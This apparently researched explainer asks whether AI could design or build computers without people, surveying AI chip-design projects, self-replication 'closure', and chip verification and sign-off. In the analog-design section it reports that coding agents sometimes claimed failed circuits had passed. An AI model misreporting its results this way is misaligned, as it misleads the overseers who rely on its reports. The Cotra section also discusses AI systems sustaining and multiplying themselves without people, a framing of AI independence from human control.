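# Could AI Make or Improve Computers Without People?

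## What would it mean for AI to make computers without people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs, and programs need computers to run on. A program can be copied onto any suitable machine in seconds at almost no cost, but a new computer needs chips, which are made in a fab, a factory that builds them on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The fab needs specialised machines, and the companies that build those machines need lenses, lasers and valves from their own suppliers. Everyone in the chain also needs electricity, transport and people who know what to do when something breaks.

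AI already helps engineers design circuits and write the software that runs on them. People disagree about how much of the remaining work it could take over, and about how much it could gain without new hardware by rewriting code for existing computers. Some of the disagreement is about factories and robots, but much of it is about what people mean by "make or improve computers without people".

### One chip, from specification to data centre

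The main processor in an AI data centre, for example, begins as a specification, a written statement of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers then describe the circuits at register-transfer level (RTL), using a language such as Verilog. This code sets out which values move where on each tick of the chip's clock, and what happens to them on the way. RTL looks like software, and at this stage it is about as easy to change.

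Wevolver's *ASIC Design*, a guide to making chips for one particular purpose, lists the next steps. Engineers check that the logic behaves correctly. Design tools turn the RTL into logic gates, the basic switches of a digital circuit. Engineers then use more tools to arrange the gates, wires, and power and clock networks into a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The same RTL can have many valid layouts, some much better than others. In the course that begins with Tampere University's *Lecture 1 Introduction* (2025), students compete to turn the same RTL into a finished layout file, scoring points for small area, high clock speed, low power and the share of the circuit that tests can reach.

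Tape-out is when the finished layout goes to the fab. Before then, fixing a mistake takes an edit and another round of checks. Afterwards, the fab makes the patterned plates that print the circuit and starts processing wafers, so fixing a mistake can take months and require a new set of plates. Companies therefore take sign-off, the decision that a design may go to manufacture, seriously.

In the fab, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, print a pattern on it, etch away the exposed or unexposed parts, and implant impurities that control how the silicon conducts. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print with it. *How are microchips made?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes the fab repeating this cycle hundreds of times, first to build the transistors and then to build the metal paths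 that connect them. ASML's *Semiconductor manufacturing process steps* reports that the whole process involves thousands of steps and takes more than three months from design to production.

A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. A wafer may hold thousands of small dies or a few dozen large ones, such as those for AI processors. *Chip fabrication* (Cafiero, 2025) explains that the rooms are ultra-clean because even a tiny imperfection can ruin a die. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Testing goes on throughout. In *From wafer to your PC*, a PC Gamer reporter who toured Intel's plants in Malaysia describes tests at every stage of cutting, sorting and assembly.

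A bare die needs a package before a computer can use it. The package protects the die, carries away heat and connects it to everything else. For an ordinary processor, Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* (2025) describes machines that fix the die to a base, seal the gap with epoxy and add a metal lid, after which the chips are tested with high voltage and heat to weed out weak ones. AI chips need more complex packaging. One of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips joins two large dies and eight stacks of memory in one package, and I-Connect007, an electronics trade outlet, reported that Blackwell wafers processed in the United States would still have to go to Taiwan to be packaged.

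The processor is a small part of what has to be built. The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, the server into a rack, and the rack into a data centre with its own power and cooling. NVIDIA says one GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system built around Blackwell chips, has 1.2 million parts made in more than 150 factories. For the newer Vera Rubin generation, it says more than a million rack components come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites.

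### Four claims that run together

"AI can build its own computers" might mean any of the following.

- AI designs hardware. It writes the RTL, produces the layout, or both. The product is a file, and the claim stops at tape-out.
- AI runs the factories. Software and robots operate a fab or a server plant from day to day, perhaps with people elsewhere still supplying chemicals, spare parts and the occasional expert.
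- AI sustains the whole chain with no people in it, including the equipment makers, the mines, the power stations and the repair of all of them.
- AI improves existing machines through software only. It might rewrite a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on an AI chip, so that the same chip does more work per second.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. If an AI system designs an excellent processor, that doesn't show that it can replace a failed pump in a fab. Conversely, a production chain that kept making one old design indefinitely would need no design ability. Better software can make existing chips more useful for years, but it doesn't add chips or replace those that burn out.

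### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, states the claim about the whole chain fairly exactly. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a set of AI systems together with their physical infrastructure: the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", meaning until growth runs into hard physical limits.

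The AI systems would first have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out. To multiply, they could begin by making their own code more efficient, or by training smaller models to do the same work, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Cotra expects those savings to run out. To keep growing after that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make wafers, print chips, and build buildings and power plants. Over a long enough period, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for hazards such as geomagnetic storms, so meeting the definition would require a good deal of new science.

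Ability alone does not satisfy the definition of self-sufficiency. If AI systems could build and maintain power plants by operating robots, but people still did the job and then vanished, the systems might not be able to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as a strength of the definition, because she expects companies to automate their part of the chain as soon as AI can do the work, and anyone who expects a long delay really disagrees with her. That seems fair, but two people can then agree entirely about what AI will be able to do in a given year and still disagree about whether it will be self-sufficient.

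Nobody will run the test. Cotra foresees an ambiguous period in which robots are common, people still do odd jobs along the supply chain, and no one can say how replaceable those people are. Weaker versions of the milestone may be easier to observe. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, discusses two ways to weaken it. One could ask how many people a given population of AIs would need, or how much those people would have to know. In one version, workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's directions, so they supply manual labor but hardly any expertise.

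Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, raised a harder problem, which is where the chain ends. Chipmaking depends on mining, transport, and suppliers who have suppliers of their own, so it is difficult to say which parts of the economy an AI population could do without. The definition doesn't narrow this down, because it includes any input that the chain cannot replace.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

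Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no condition. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three thresholds for the degrees of automation on either side of it. The method is to imagine removing all the people from one sector of the economy and ask how far output would fall, then to do the same with the people back in place and the machines, or the AI, removed.

A sector reaches adequacy once it could still produce something without people, even if the machines worked very badly. It reaches parity once removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy once removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because for anyone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar, giving the computer a human partner only adds cost.

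Farming shows why the effect of removing machines should be measured separately from the effect of removing people. Without machines, farmers would be back to medieval methods, and yields would fall by well over 90 percent. Output would fall by 100 percent without people, because the tractors and harvesters would stand idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other productive. A sector can therefore depend almost completely on machinery and still fall short of adequacy, and figures for how much AI adds to a company's output do not show what the AI could do alone.

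A sector cannot reach parity before it reaches adequacy. It cannot lose more than all of its output, so if losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, losing the people must reduce it by less than 100 percent. This reasoning doesn't provide a way to observe when a sector reaches adequacy, since no company would hand its work to machines as soon as they could barely manage it.

Cotra applies the scale's three thresholds to two domains. AI research is devising and training better models. AI production is everything that goes into making and running them, from chips, fabs and equipment makers to power plants. Cotra gives a best guess for the date of each of the six resulting milestones.

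Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, but production can be adequate without being self-sufficient. Suppose a chain without people made 1,000 working chips a month while 5,000 old ones failed. It would count as adequate because its output is above zero, but it would be running out of working chips. A self-sufficient chain would have to make chips, and everything in the chain that they depend on, faster than they wear out.

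### Closure

Whether a production chain can replace parts faster than they wear out depends on what engineers call closure, the share of its own parts and inputs that the chain can make. The RepRap Snappy, a hobbyist's 3D printer, can print 73 percent of its own parts by volume, and its owner has to buy the rest.

*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a NASA study available from the National Space Society (NSS), examines in detail a factory that would build copies of itself out of lunar soil. To achieve what the study calls closure, the factory must be able to shape matter in every way its own construction requires, generate enough energy in the right form, and command and control the whole process. It must also make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper hosted by Carleton University, points out that the factory must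 also make the tools that make the parts.

Each tool has parts that need further tools. According to the NASA study, the list of parts is finite only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part that the system does not yet have. Starting with *N* parts and an average of *r* new ones for each, the total is *N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), or *N*/(1 − *r*). The list doubles when *r* is 0.5 and grows tenfold when *r* is 0.9, so a modest difference in how far machines can share parts and tools makes a large difference to the size of the smallest factory that could copy itself.

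Human industry as a whole does converge. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the argument that the factories of the United States, taken as a system, must be able to produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" This settles the question for matter and energy, but it leaves open whether AI could control such a system without people, because people run those factories. The book offers computer viruses as proof that artificial systems can also achieve closure of information, but they are weak evidence here because a virus copies itself onto computers that people have built, powered and repaired.

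A manufacturing system can have high closure and still depend on imports it cannot run without. The early studies that NSS cites put closure at 90 to 96 percent for certain kinds of manufacturing in space, with the remaining 4 to 10 percent arriving from Earth as "vitamin parts", of which microelectronics are the leading example. Chips are light and therefore cheap to ship, but making them takes heavy equipment. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at several tons of machinery to several ounces of chips, or about 35,000 to one. Importing chips therefore makes sense for a lunar factory with a supply line. But if an AI population had no outside supplier, a production chain that made 96 percent of its own mass and none of its own chips would run only until its existing chips failed.

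The last few percent of closure can also require the most raw material. In the NASA study's calculations, a factory with roughly the material mix of American industry, 84 chemical elements, would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product to reach complete materials closure, but at most 14 kilograms to exceed 90 percent. A simpler design with 18 elements reached full closure at 45 kilograms. These figures do not carry over to Earth, where ores are far richer than lunar soil, but the gap would have the same cause, since each additional rare ingredient needs its own mine and process.

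### Verification and validation

Whoever or whatever runs such a chain must also verify and validate its products. Verification means checking that a design or program meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the result does what its users need, including where the specification is incomplete or wrong. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as checking whether "the product was done right" and validation as checking whether "the right product was done". *System Verification*, in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, similarly links validation to working on the right problem.

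A circuit can meet its specification and still be wrong for its use. Suppose a circuit adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255, and its specification requires it to output the lowest eight binary digits of the sum. A computer can test all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs in an instant. The circuit passes every test, so verification is complete. A shop then builds the circuit into a till. When a customer buys one item for 200 and another for 100, the till shows 44, because the sum, 300, needs nine binary digits and the specification required the circuit to drop the ninth.

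Further verification would not have caught this error, because the fault is in the specification. Validation would have caught it, if someone had tried the adder on real purchases or asked beforehand what the shop sells. NASA's handbook recommends validation in every phase of development, on models if necessary, because early corrections are cheaper. Chipmakers also do both kinds of checking on the physical product. Intel tests each packaged chip against its specifications, then runs it through simulated customer use on different operating systems. Adding one line to the shop's specification would fix the error and let a machine check for it from then on, but somebody first had to know that 44 was the wrong price.

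## How much of a chip can AI design by itself?

All the work before tape-out is done in computer files, so an AI system can attempt all of it. In December 2025 Verkor, a chip-design start-up, gave its system a page of requirements for a small processor and got back a finished layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes the run step by step.

### From 219 words to a layout

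Design Conductor equips general-purpose language models for long projects by letting them edit files, run commands, hand parts of the job to subagents (further sessions of the same models) and keep notes from one session to the next. The user's only instructions were a 219-word request for VerCore, a processor that runs programs written for RISC-V. RISC-V is a published set of basic commands that anyone may build a processor to carry out.

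VerCore was to have a five-stage pipeline, which could work on five instructions at once, each at a different step. It had to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, aim for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz (1.6 billion cycles a second), and score as high as possible on CoreMark, a small standard test of processor speed. The document also named the layout software, and the system had access to Spike, a program that imitates a RISC-V processor. People had therefore chosen the instruction set, the general form of the processor and the standard of correctness before the system began.

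The system first wrote a design proposal that set out what each pipeline stage does and what happens when an instruction needs a result that an earlier one hasn't finished computing. Subagents reviewed the proposal before any circuit code was written. For the multiplier, a subagent traced seven situations cycle by cycle, such as a multiplication followed immediately by an addition that uses its result. It approved the design but raised two major and three minor concerns.

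The system then wrote the RTL one module at a time. With each module, it wrote a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the module and checks its outputs, and it moved on only when the tests passed.

Because modules that work separately can still fail together, the system built a larger testbench that ran the same program on the simulated VerCore and on Spike, and compared their registers (the processor's small internal stores) and memory use. In one test, a register received the wrong value. The system converted the recorded signals into a table, searched it with a Python script and traced the fault to a jump. VerCore had already fetched the instruction after the jump, and it carried out that instruction because the logic for discarding it did not work. The system repaired such faults until VerCore's results matched Spike's on every test program, including CoreMark itself.

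A correct circuit may still be too slow. In each clock cycle, signals have to get through all the logic between one bank of registers and the next, so the slowest of these paths limits the clock rate. At 1.6 GHz, a cycle lasts 0.625 billionths of a second. Getting every path under the limit is called timing closure. To do this, Design Conductor ran the layout tools, read their timing reports and rewrote the RTL, arriving at a multiplier with four evenly balanced stages. It also took several versions of the pipeline through layout. A branch to another part of the program wasted two cycles in some versions and one in others. The one-cycle design put more logic on the slowest path, but the system found that signals could still get through in time, and it ended up with much the same solution as the original five-stage MIPS processor.

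The run took 12 hours. The final layout fits in a square about as wide as a human hair. It runs at 1.48 GHz, below the requested 1.6 GHz, although Verkor chose when to end the run and more time might have helped. It scores 3261 on the CoreMark benchmark, which Verkor compares with the score of an Intel Celeron SU2300 from 2011.

### The limits of VerCore

The comparison with the Celeron is generous to VerCore because it rests on a single small benchmark. VerCore lacks its own cache, the fast memory that keeps a processor supplied with data. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* calls it a fairly straightforward design by industry standards.

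The clock rate is also an estimate. Design tools need a process design kit, a set of files describing the transistors and wires that a particular fab can make. Verkor used ASAP7, a public kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process for teaching and research. No fab runs that process, so nobody has manufactured VerCore. Making it would require a new layout for a real fab's process.

Some people in the industry also objected that the models' training data may have included openly available RISC-V processors. Verkor's team calls this objection specious. Training data can't explain the whole result, since the system had to find and repair its own faults and meet timing with its own layout. But a five-stage RISC-V core is a standard exercise and a poor test of originality.

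The team is more worried about how the models reason about circuits. Lines of Verilog describe pieces of hardware that all work at the same time, even though the code looks like a program that runs from top to bottom. The models sometimes failed to account for this. In one case, the system concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the chip. The timing reports exposed such mistakes, but this took time and computing. Once, when the design missed its timing target, the system began adding pipeline stages before looking for a simpler cause.

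The specification also had to be exact. Design Conductor sometimes produced a much worse processor when the specification left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction. When the limit was included, the system added a counter to its testbench and checked the figure itself. Krishna and his co-authors conclude that experienced architects must still guide systems like theirs. They also predict that teams with such systems will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, instead of 18 to 36. VerCore is too simple to support that forecast, which comes from the company that makes the tool.

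### Larger designs since March 2026

Verkor's next report, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), answers some of these objections. It describes VerTQ, a circuit that compresses a language model's working memory and does part of the model's arithmetic on the compressed data. Its authors knew of no earlier hardware for this compression method, and so of no finished design the system could imitate. The user supplied a rough idea, papers on the method and a software version of it. Over 80 hours the system chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and fitted the design to an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. One version of VerTQ has 5,129 arithmetic units.

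During testing, the system found that its circuit for computing exponentials was inaccurate for some inputs, and it replaced the formula with a better one. But some of the testing was limited. The full simulation used a real language model but only 64 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of text, because Verkor had too few servers for more. The user had also told the system to leave out all error handling, which a commercial chip would need. Verkor considers human review the main bottleneck, and the only remedy it has found is for designers to think through the important constraints beforehand. Neither Verkor paper reports a manufactured chip.

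Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, came closer to hardware in August 2026 with an AI accelerator called Redwood. Two people wrote the architectural specification, and the company's AI system produced the RTL, tests, firmware and kernels in under two weeks. The analyst Jon Peddie describes the project as "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (2026). The prototype is a version called Redwood Nano, which runs language models on an FPGA at 250 MHz, so the logic works outside a simulator. The projection is for a chip that hasn't been made. The company advertises 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano at about half the power, but only the Jetson figures were measured on a finished chip, while the Redwood figures are projected from the FPGA to a Samsung manufacturing process.

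In November the same company let its agents choose the architecture as well. People picked 25 test programs for this design, called Frostbite, and let the agents tune it on ten of them. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the agents read the research literature and settled on interaction nets, an idea from 1990 in which a program is a web of nodes that the processor keeps rewriting in pairs. The team deleted the agents' first specification, which was 141 pages long, after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible.

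Frostbite was 6.02 times as efficient as a conventional core on the ten tuning programs and 3.83 times as efficient on the 15 that the agents had not seen. The second figure is the better guide to what a user would get, but it too comes from simulation, and the comparison is with a simple core that the company won't name. Existing software does not run on Frostbite.

All of these are digital circuits. Analog circuits handle continuously varying voltages, and tiny electrical effects between neighbouring wires can ruin them, so a circuit can fail even if its diagram is correct. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) gave analog design tasks to general coding agents with no special training in circuits. One agent started from a cleaned-up version of an older design and, in 18.9 hours without human help, produced an 11-bit converter, which turns a voltage into a number. The layout obeyed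 the manufacturing rules, matched its circuit diagram and met its targets in a simulation that included the wiring effects. Other agents designed larger blocks from a specification alone.

The agents needed supervision. Without a target for area, they drew layouts that were far too large, in one case by a factor of about five. An unsupervised agent laid out a 13-bit converter in 28.6 minutes, but the result missed its target. Agents sometimes reported that a failed circuit had passed, so Yoshioka's supervised runs included an independent check that reran the tools and recalculated the results from raw simulation data. The simulations also left out the small random differences between manufactured transistors, which matter a great deal in analog design.

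Yoshioka used a public design kit for a 130-nanometre process. Commercial kits are confidential, and designers are not allowed to send them to a model in the cloud. Yoshioka therefore tested two open-weight models, which a company could run on its own machines, on six tasks with a commercial 65-nanometre kit. Kimi K3 passed five and MiniMax M3 passed two, and neither could find a fault from its symptoms. A company may therefore be unable to use the strongest model on its most advanced designs unless the fab and the model's developer agree on terms.

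### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Unlike these projects, Jalapeño is a large commercial chip that has been built, and people designed it with help from AI. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June with the chip company Broadcom. It is made for inference, which means running a language model after training.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits the company's models with exploring possible implementations and shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification. The models also improved the chip's arithmetic circuits, as Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve has done on a Google chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports OpenAI's figures for the gain. AI assistance cut the area of the matrix engine, which multiplies large grids of numbers, by 10 percent, and the area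 of the units that apply one operation to many numbers by 8 percent. Smaller circuits let engineers fit more computing power on the same silicon. The models improved blocks within the architecture, but OpenAI does not credit them with designing the architecture itself.

OpenAI engineers led by Richard Ho designed that architecture around the kernels and memory traffic of the company's models. Broadcom turned the design into something a fab can make (silicon implementation) and supplied networking technology. Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the main die on N3P, one of its most advanced processes.

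OpenAI gives the time from initial design to tape-out as nine months and believes this to be the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months to the same tape-out, in November 2025. The counts start at different events. Sixteen months before November 2025 is the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team, and nine months before is about February 2025. The seven months between them went on recruitment and early work. Shan and colleagues regard some of that work as design, and OpenAI doesn't say which event it counts as the start. (Their article mentions another nine months, from tape-out to the August 2026 results, which is easy to confuse with OpenAI's figure.)

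How impressive the schedule looks depends largely on the starting point. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved typical development times. Nine months is half the low end of Verkor's range of 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip, while 16 months is only slightly below that range. Neither figure isolates what AI contributed, because nobody also designed Jalapeño without AI for comparison. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also point to heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team, and Broadcom's experience must have helped.

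The chip's performance doesn't show how much of it AI designed, either. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems on three public models, and SemiAnalysis watched some of the runs in the laboratory. That is good evidence that Jalapeño works, but it would be equally good evidence if people had designed every circuit by hand.

### AlphaChip and Enlightenment-1

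AI had designed parts of chips, and one entire processor, before either project. In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns by trial and error where to place a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that existing placement software often did better. The Google team replied that the group had used much less computing power and had not first trained the system on earlier chips, which the method depends on. The dispute concerns one step of physical design, and even by Google's description, people had already designed the logic that AlphaChip arranged.

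Enlightenment-1 is the reverse case, in which the AI produced the logic. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* (2024) describes a method that receives only examples of what a RISC-V processor should output for given inputs, with no circuit code. It starts with a crude guess, such as "the output is always 0". It then splits the guess into two cases according to one bit of the input, makes a new guess for each, and repeats the process. To keep the number of cases from growing too large, it merges those that appear to behave alike. After less than five hours, the circuit was more than 99.99999999999 percent accurate on the validation tests.

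The researchers then used scripts to produce a layout and had the chip made on an old 65-nanometre process. It runs at 300 MHz, boots Linux and performs about as well as an Intel 80486SX from 1991. The 8-bit processor from New York University's Chip-Chat project, which engineers designed through long conversations with a language model, had 999 logic gates, while Enlightenment-1 has four million. NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”* describes the manufactured result as the first chip designed through such conversations. Enlightenment-1's method needs a supply of correct answers, so something that behaves like the desired processor must already exist. VerCore is a far smaller design with a more modern speed, and its designers could describe what they wanted in words.

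### What companies can buy

AlphaChip's creators later founded Ricursive Intelligence. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, values the company at $4 billion and places it among those that aim to deliver custom designs or finished chips rather than sell tools to other chip designers. According to the company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, it trained its own language model to power its design platform and released a general-purpose variant. The variant's headline result is a coding benchmark score, which is only indirect evidence about chip design.

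The established suppliers of design software sell agents that operate their existing tools. Cadence launched what it calls a fully autonomous virtual engineer in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* repeats the company's claim of "Level 5 autonomy" for design and verification tasks. Synopsys has a platform of seven specialised agents, due for general release by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). Downing's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* also covers Siemens and notes that the three companies mean different things by "autonomous", though all their agents rely on older tools. This reliance is useful because a conventional checker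 can confirm or refute an agent's report that a layout obeys the fab's rules.

Customers are adopting these products for everyday work. Evertiq's *Rambus, ChipAgents to accelerate chip design with agentic AI* (2026) reports that the chip company Rambus is introducing one start-up's agents across its design and verification teams. *Comment TSMC compte utiliser des agents IA pour concevoir plus vite* (Guyot, 2026) reports that TSMC has demonstrated an agent that writes the scripts for placing and wiring the components of a 1.4-nanometre chip, a job that can take weeks.

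NVIDIA has published results for agents with narrower jobs. One writes the code that checks a layout against a manufacturing rule. Writing that code used to take weeks, and the agent takes four minutes on average. Another agent resolves 86 percent of a set of timing faults, none of which a standard approach could resolve, but it follows a prepared map of debugging steps. This fits the results of *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), where 11 models tested on 353 physical-design tasks understood the concepts much better than they could operate the tools. Four months later, Yoshioka's agents ran the whole tool chain themselves, so the gap seems to be closing, at least for single blocks on older processes.

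### What "designed by AI" covers

The phrase has described all of the following.

| Design | What people supplied | What the AI system produced | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip layouts | The logic and the rest of the physical design | Positions of the large blocks | Google's AI chips |
| Enlightenment-1 | An instruction set, a source of correct examples, layout scripts | The processor's logic | A manufactured 65 nm chip |
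| VerCore | A 219-word specification, Spike, layout tools | Detailed design, RTL, tests, layout | Files for a research process |
| VerTQ | A concept and a software version | Architecture, RTL, tests, FPGA layout | A simulated design fitted to an FPGA |
| Redwood | An architectural specification | RTL, tests, firmware, kernels | A version running on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | Test programs and a goal | Architecture, circuit design, layout | A simulation |
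| Jalapeño | The architecture, silicon implementation and systems | Design options, smaller arithmetic blocks, faster checking | Working samples |

Most of the designs in which AI did the most work have not been manufactured. Enlightenment-1 is the exception, but it matches a processor from 1991. For current data-centre chips, the evidence shows that AI has improved parts of the design and sped up the work of large teams, but not yet that an AI system has taken such a chip from an idea to tape-out.

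The more independent systems also had a way to detect their errors. VerCore had Spike, VerTQ had a software version of the same algorithm, and Enlightenment-1 had its examples. Frostbite's agents had no existing design to compare with, and they wrote 141 pages before a circuit showed the problem. In *Architecture 2.0*, Reddi expects human architects to spend more of their time deciding what a design is for, what counts as evidence that it works, and when to reject it. Verkor's experience fits that expectation, because a person had to know to write the one line about cycles per instruction that made the difference between a good processor and a poor one.

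## How is a chip shown to work, and who decides?

Verkor could leave its system unattended for 12 hours because the system could check its design against Spike, the program that imitates a RISC-V processor. Comparing a design with a reference like Spike is one of several checks on a commercial chip. The checks before tape-out look for mistakes in the design, which would be in every copy. Most later checks look for manufacturing flaws in individual chips, which can occur even when the design is correct.

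| Check | What it catches | Can a machine run it alone? | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Wrong results in the cases tried | Yes | What counts as a right result |
| Coverage measurement | Parts of the design that no test reached | Yes | Which gaps are harmless |
| Formal checking | Any case that breaks a stated rule | Yes, if the circuit is not too large | Whether the rules and assumptions are the right ones |
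| Timing and layout checks | Late signals, and shapes the fab can't make | Yes | Operating conditions, margins and exceptions |
| Bring-up of the first chips | Design errors that appear only in real silicon | In part | The cause of a fault, and whether to live with it |
| Production test | Defects in individual chips | Yes | How much testing is worth paying for |
| Burn-in and qualification | Weak chips, and designs that wear out early | Yes, once people have chosen the stresses | How hours of stress translate into years of use |

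Sign-off comes after the timing and layout checks. Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute change to the RTL the most expensive and painful part of designing a chip, because it undoes earlier work and may add new bugs. Such a change still costs less than a failed tape-out.

### Why simulation can't cover every case

Computers can simulate a design and compare it with a reference model day and night. When their results differ, someone has to find out which is wrong, and Design Conductor did much of that work too. But if the design and the reference model contain the same mistake, the test still passes.

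The adder in the shop's till had 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, but an adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if a billion computers shared the work and each tested a billion pairs a second, testing them all would take about 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

Processors are harder to check, because what they do next depends on the values they already hold. VerCore has 31 registers that a program can change, each 32 bits wide. Together they can hold 2⁹⁹² different combinations of values, a 299-digit number, not counting what the pipeline and memory hold.

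Engineers therefore run a tiny sample of the possible cases and measure its coverage. Structural coverage is the share of the code's lines and conditions that the tests exercised, and the share of its signals that switched. Functional coverage is the share of the situations listed in the verification plan that came up during testing, such as an interrupt in the middle of a multiplication. In slides on sign-off at the AI chip company Graphcore, Wood (2020) sets the structural target at 100 percent. Engineers may waive a gap if they can justify it, but they review the waivers at every tape-out. Wood also calls for random testing to continue for more than ten times as many tests as it took to find the last bug.

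A circuit can be wrong even when its tests achieve full coverage. If a multiplier fails for only one pair of numbers, a few ordinary multiplications may run every line of its code without revealing the fault.

### What a proof settles

Formal tools reason about a circuit's logic, so they don't have to try the inputs one by one. A simple 64-bit adder shows how this can work. It has 64 identical stages, one for each binary digit. Each stage takes a digit from each number, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the stage before. It produces a digit of the sum, *s*, and a carry *d* for the next stage. The stage is correct if

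*a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*d*.

All three inputs are 0 or 1, so there are only eight cases to check. Now multiply each stage's equation by the value of its digit (1, 2, 4 and so on) and add up all 64 equations. Every carry between two stages appears once on each side and cancels. If no carry enters the first stage, what remains is

*A* + *B* = *S* + 2⁶⁴*C*,

where *A* and *B* are the two inputs, *S* is the 64-digit output and *C* is the carry out of the last stage. So 512 small checks and some algebra cover all 2¹²⁸ cases. Most real circuits are less regular, and the tools usually search for an input that breaks the rule and try to prove that there is none. They too avoid listing the cases.

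For the till's eight-digit adder, the same equation is *A* + *B* = *S* + 256*C*. The two purchases give 200 + 100 = 44 + 256, which is true. The proof holds, but the customer still pays 44 because the till shows only *S*.

Chip companies use formal tools for two main jobs. One is equivalence checking, which proves that two descriptions of a circuit do the same thing, such as the RTL and the logic gates that a design tool made from it. This catches mistakes made by the tool or in a late edit. A machine can do nearly all of the checking because the RTL serves as the specification, but for the same reason the check can't catch errors in the RTL itself.

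In property checking, an engineer writes a rule, such as "every memory request gets an answer within 20 cycles". A software tool then proves that the design always follows the rule, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time or memory, which often happens with large designs. The proof usually depends on assumptions about neighbouring circuits, such as that they never send two requests at once. If one of them does, the proof no longer applies. OpenTitan's *Ascon Checklist*, for an encryption circuit in an open-source security chip, therefore has separate lines for writing all the rules and reviewing all the assumptions.

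A rule can be proved only if someone has thought of it. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a product can fail even when every block is correct and every formal property passes. These failures tend to come from interactions between hardware, firmware and power management, which different teams own. Some of these interactions are "never stated explicitly until bring-up exposes them".

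### Timing and layout

Software checks the timing of every path with both fast and slow transistors, at high and low voltages and temperatures. Other programs check that the layout obeys the fab's rules and that its transistors and wires match the intended circuit.

These checks are automatic, but their results are reliable only if the figures entered are accurate. VerCore's user told the system to assume that input signals would arrive 70 percent of the way through each clock cycle. If the real memory delivered them at 80 percent, the timing report would still show no problem, but the processor might fail. Designers also leave some speed and voltage in reserve because transistors slow down with age, and someone has to choose how much.

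Library characterisation determines the delay of each type of gate through a long series of simulations under different conditions. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an engineer asks an agent to characterise a whole library, tells it to fix any problems by itself, and leaves it running overnight. Siemens says work that used to take weeks now takes days. The agent runs the simulators and repairs faulty set-ups, but conventional physics-based software still calculates the delays.

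### Who signs off

Someone has to decide from all these results whether a design is ready. In the OpenTitan project, a technical committee decides when a design may move from one stage to the next, up to what OpenTitan's *Hardware Development Stages* calls silicon-ready sign-off. At Graphcore, according to Wood, engineers filled in a certificate listing every important check. Reviewers passed quickly over the items marked "yes" and discussed the rest. After a near miss, the team added a check to the certificate template.

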